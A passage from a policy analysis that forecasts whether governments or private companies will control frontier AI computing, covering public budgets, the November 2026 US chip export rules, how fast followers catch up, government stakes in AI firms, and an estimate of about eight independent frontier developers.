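Pilz and colleagues come closest to forecasting that companies will lead in AI compute. Unlike companies, a research ministry cannot attract investors by building better models, and most foreign governments' projects are small compared with the leading American machines. China has both companies and public money, but it has struggled to make or import the lithography machines that print circuits on advanced chips.

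### Can public budgets keep up?

The cost of a computer near the frontier depends on how large the leaders' machines become. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) considers three possible costs for the computer behind the largest training run in 2030: $30 billion if investment stalls, $200 billion if past trends continue, and $1 trillion if investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. A machine a tenth as large would cost roughly $3 billion, $20 billion or $100 billion.

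Many rich countries could afford to spend $3 billion once. If a machine cost $20 billion, the EU's entire fund for up to five AI gigafactories would buy about one. The $30 billion scenario looks out of date, because Colossus 2 had already cost an estimated $35.8 billion by June 2026, though that estimate may include buildings.

Governments would also have to buy much more often than they do now. Suppose a government wants its machine to have at least a tenth of the leader's performance for four years. In supercomputing, where the leading HPL score has doubled about every 30 months since 2020, the machine would have to start with

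0.1 × 2^(48/30) ≈ 0.30

of the leader's performance. Leading AI machines grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, the starting figure is

0.1 × 2.5^4 ≈ 3.9.

The government would have to start with a machine almost four times as powerful as the world's largest. No country is likely to do that, so the government would have to add chips every year or two instead.

A regular programme on this scale would be expensive but possible. Common Dreams relays a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over about a decade, or roughly $52 billion a year. A public programme a tenth as large would need about $5 billion every year, the figure given for the entire Genesis Mission. A large country could afford this if it treated AI computers as part of national defence, but a science ministry that replaces its main computer every five to ten years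 could not. On the budget test, the company-led forecast is therefore more likely to hold for most governments unless growth slows sharply.

### Will chip suppliers and their governments sell?

Factories could probably make enough chips for public buyers. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the world could produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, when the leading machine might use two million. A machine a tenth as large would need 200,000, less than 3% of the lowest estimate. It is harder to predict whether the US government will let American companies sell these chips.

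A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials suspect that chips sent there go on to China. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a licence for about 40 other countries. The rule also formally cancels the Biden-era country tiers.

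The rule restricts renting out computers as well as selling chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, which the 2022 chip rule also used, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 0.05% of Colossus 2. Chinese developers can still rent small amounts of compute abroad without a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model.

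Allied countries can still buy American chips, but the conditions on their use continue after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can require a new American authorisation if the owner begins using them for restricted customers. The US government therefore keeps some control over a foreign public machine for as long as it runs.

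The rule also favours American companies over local buyers in the five added countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company could therefore expand in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian public centre would need. Malaysia already hosts one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, and the exemption makes such sites more likely to serve foreign companies.

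Washington also has financial reasons to keep selling. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China gives the US government an estimated 15–20% of the proceeds. A complete ban would end that income and encourage customers to look for other suppliers. Washington could still refuse to supply a public project that threatened the American lead, but no project has come close enough to that lead to test this. The chips in today's public machines are therefore good evidence that the United States will sell allies a useful computer, but much weaker evidence that it will sell them one that rivals those of its own companies.

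### Is it enough to be a few years behind?

A slower supercomputer can still produce a useful weather forecast, whatever other countries own. Whether the same is true of AI depends partly on how quickly followers can reproduce the leaders' work. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse this with a simple model:

performance = A(H(i)).

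Here, i is the money spent on training, H converts money into arithmetic operations, and A converts operations into model performance. Cheaper chips improve H, and better training methods improve A. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, which helps followers, and raises the performance any fixed budget can buy, which helps leaders as well.

The cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

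These effects allow a rough estimate of a follower's delay. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates the gain from better training methods at 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain of 2.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of today's largest training budget could match today's best model in about one to two and a half years. With a hundredth of the budget, it would take about two to five years.

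Spending on the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year. If that continued for two and a half years, the leader's budget would grow almost 16-fold. A follower that had kept its budget constant would by then have caught up with the old frontier, but it would be further behind the new one, with less than 1% of the leader's budget.

The calculation favors followers because it assumes they learn the new methods as soon as the leaders do. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips and use them before anyone else can. Followers can still make their own discoveries, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model, and hire people who have worked for the leaders.

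#### When a lead matters

Followers catch up more easily where better performance stops being useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A public model that translates official letters or answers questions about benefits might also become good enough that further improvement adds little. A small lead matters more in direct competition, such as financial trading, where a firm with a slightly faster program can take the whole profit.

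In many national security contests, a rival's progress can leave a country worse off. A rival's better hacking model can do this in a way that a better weather model does not. The supercomputer record is therefore a poor guide to how long a government would tolerate being behind in AI used for cyberattack or defence.

The argument about "meek" models also depends on the task. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish performance, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word, from capability, such as whether it can solve a coding problem. Performance usually improves smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly after a small gain in performance. Two models could therefore have nearly the same prediction error while only one can do a particular job. Even if a follower's model is equally good, the owner of a larger computer has an advantage because it can run more copies.

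A government may not need to train its own model. Companies sometimes release a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and anyone with a suitable computer can then run and adapt the model. This makes the many-machines forecast more plausible, because a fairly small public computer can run such a model. But the government still depends on developers to release newer models.

### Will revenue keep paying for expansion?

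The forecast that companies will lead depends on customers and investors continuing to pay for larger machines. Common Dreams, relaying press reports, says that Anthropic is preparing to raise more than $100 billion from public investors at a valuation near $2 trillion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80% (some $414 billion) of its reported $518 billion in computing commitments. These binding commitments should keep construction going through a bad year, but they also mean that a long shortfall in revenue could put the company and the firms that build for it in serious trouble.

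Companies could slow model development well before they ran out of money. A Townhall column cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to serve users and most of the rest to develop new models. A company short of cash could shift chips from its next training run to paying customers. The column argues for this shift and does not name the source of the estimate, so the figure deserves caution.

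Governments would not quickly take the lead even if private growth stopped. Suppose Colossus 2 stayed at its November 2026 size of 1.475 million H100-equivalents, while the best public machine started at El Capitan's 44,000 and grew 1.9-fold a year, the rate for leading public machines between 2019 and early 2025. The public machine would reach a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity in about two years and equal it in about five and a half. A single purchase as large as Argonne's planned Solstice would pass the one-tenth mark immediately.

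A financial crash could speed this up if bankrupt owners sold their sites cheaply and governments bought them, but it would probably also make governments more reluctant to spend on AI. A slowdown is therefore the most likely way for several states to come near the frontier, though it would take years and governments would have to keep buying after companies had stopped.

### Taking over instead of building

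The US government can also gain influence over private machines by taking stakes in companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the government has committed about $10 billion for its stakes, mostly for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump wanted stakes in AI companies too. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of leading developers each giving the government a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

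Buying such stakes would be expensive. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 5% of Anthropic would be worth $100 billion, about 11 times what the government agreed to pay for its share of Intel. The companies would probably have to give the shares away, as Altman suggested. A 5% stake would also be too small to make the companies' machines state-backed.

Governments can get more control while owning less. The United States has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions, and Kim reports that some people want similar shares in AI companies. Developers have also committed $2.4 billion of computing to the Genesis Mission, according to Townhall. That is about 7% of the estimated cost of Colossus 2, and the government gets the computing without building or replacing a machine.

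Organised groups oppose going further. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control, though frequent calls don't show that governments usually act on them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares in a company is like a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Some Democratic lawmakers want to investigate the existing stakes, and their party will control Congress in 2027.

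The state-led forecast is therefore most likely to come true through contracts, shares and veto rights, with private companies still running the machines. A war or a much worse cyberattack could lead to a full takeover. Only the United States and China currently have frontier companies under their control, so only they can take either route. Another government could seize a foreign company's site on its territory, but it would probably lose access to the next generation of chips.

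### How many models will be near the frontier?

Forecasts about AI models give a partial check on these arguments. Epoch AI projects how much compute the largest training run will use, based on investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute used to train other models will be distributed below that maximum in roughly the same pattern as since 2010. Its three scenarios give very different totals for notable models, which include leading, influential and widely used ones.

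| Scenario | Main assumption | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Total above 10^26 operations by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Investment levels off, and only one or two developers sustain it | 3 | 61 |
| Median | Past trends continue | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | Investment grows quickly and spreads widely | 56 | 528 |

A model is "near" the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the largest run's computation. The 2030 column counts one year's models and the last column is a running total, but even allowing for that, the two measures give different impressions of how AI is spreading. In the median scenario, hundreds of models pass a fixed threshold, but only 11 are near the frontier, which by then is far above that threshold.

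Germany's JUPITER, a public machine with about 24,000 chips, could train a model using 10^26 operations in roughly five months if it ran as efficiently as the Swiss machine that trained the Apertus model. The new model would use about 15 times as much computation as Apertus did, but by 2030 it would be ordinary, one of hundreds at that scale. This fits the forecast of many machines well.

The number of models near the frontier is less certain. A typical year since 2010 had three such models, and Epoch AI describes the upward trend behind the median figure as weak. Epoch AI considers the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely. That scenario would need about 700 gigawatts for training alone, while projections for all AI data centres in 2030 centre on about 100 gigawatts.

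### An estimate of independent frontier developers

Epoch AI counts models and says the number of developers has yet to be forecast. A rough estimate of that number can start with the countries able to host a machine a tenth as large as the projected leader in 2030. A machine that size would need about 0.9 gigawatts of power and would cost about $20 billion for chips and other hardware, plus another $9 billion for buildings.

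Assume that 20 countries could host it. This is more than the dozen or so with a TOP500 machine at least a twentieth as fast as the leader, because places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates can host large AI sites without having a fast scientific computer. The United States and China need separate treatment, since each already has several developers. The other 18 countries have to meet three further conditions:

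1. Someone in the country, public or private, can spend about $29 billion. Assume that a third can, which leaves six countries.
2. The country can get the chips. Assume that two-thirds of the six can, which leaves four.
3. A team there has the skill to train a frontier model and can reserve the machine for long enough. Assume that a quarter of the four have one, which leaves one.

The United States now has five developers with access to the largest machines: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Assume that all five are still independent in 2030. Assume two for China, whose largest known site had about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity but whose companies could combine several sites. The total is

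5 + 2 + (18 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 8 developers.

The shares are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones. In the table, one assumption changes at a time and the rest stay fixed.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Total developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developers | 1 | 5 | 7 | 4 to 10 |
| Chinese developers | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 to 10 |
| Other countries able to host | 12 | 18 | 24 | 7.7 to 8.3 |
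| Share of those with the money | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 7.5 to 9 |
| Share of those with chips | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 7 to 8.5 |
| Share of those with a team | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 7 to 10 |

The number of American developers changes the answer most. In the low case, the government merges the five companies' work into a single national project, leaving one American developer. This is the strongest form of state leadership, and it would halve the world total. The high case adds two more large companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

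For other countries, the most important condition is having a team. The number of countries able to host a machine matters little, since six more hosts add only a third of a developer on average. This is a problem for forecasts based on the TOP500, which records machines but not teams.

The number of developers could rise further if several conditions improved together. If growth slowed enough for two-thirds of the 18 countries to afford a machine, and three-quarters of those with chips had a capable team, these countries would have six developers instead of one, and the world would have 13. Improving only affordability would add one developer, and improving only the share with capable teams would add two. The world total ranges from one, with every assumption at its low value, to 23, with every assumption at its high value.

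Epoch AI's projections suggest a central figure slightly below eight. In its conservative scenario, one or two developers produce three models a year, or 1.5 to three each. At those rates, the 11 models in the median scenario would come from about four to seven developers. The comparison is loose, because a developer may release several large models in one year and none in the next. The estimate of eight could also be too low, because it leaves out developers that rent a machine in another country.

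### How shared suppliers reduce independence

Eight developers could make separate decisions about what to train and still depend on the same few organisations. Suppose the five American developers and the one in another country use American chips, while the two in China use Chinese ones. A single decision in Washington could then affect six of the eight. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of each group's share, and the inverse of that sum gives an effective number of groups:

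1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6.

In a chip supply shock, eight developers would be equivalent to fewer than two equal and independent ones. This calculation overstates China's independence if its developers still use some American chips or need foreign equipment to make their own.

A manufacturer with too few chips for every buyer can also decide which developer trains its next model first. Public buyers are at a disadvantage because they order less often than the large companies and usually have to follow slower purchasing rules. Developers that rent computing capacity, such as Anthropic, also depend on the companies they rent from.

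Designing a chip domestically would remove only part of this dependence, since the designer may still need TSMC's factories in Taiwan, as Fujitsu did for Fugaku. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside American controls. If a government designed its own AI processor but had it made abroad, the factory might still need permission from the United States.
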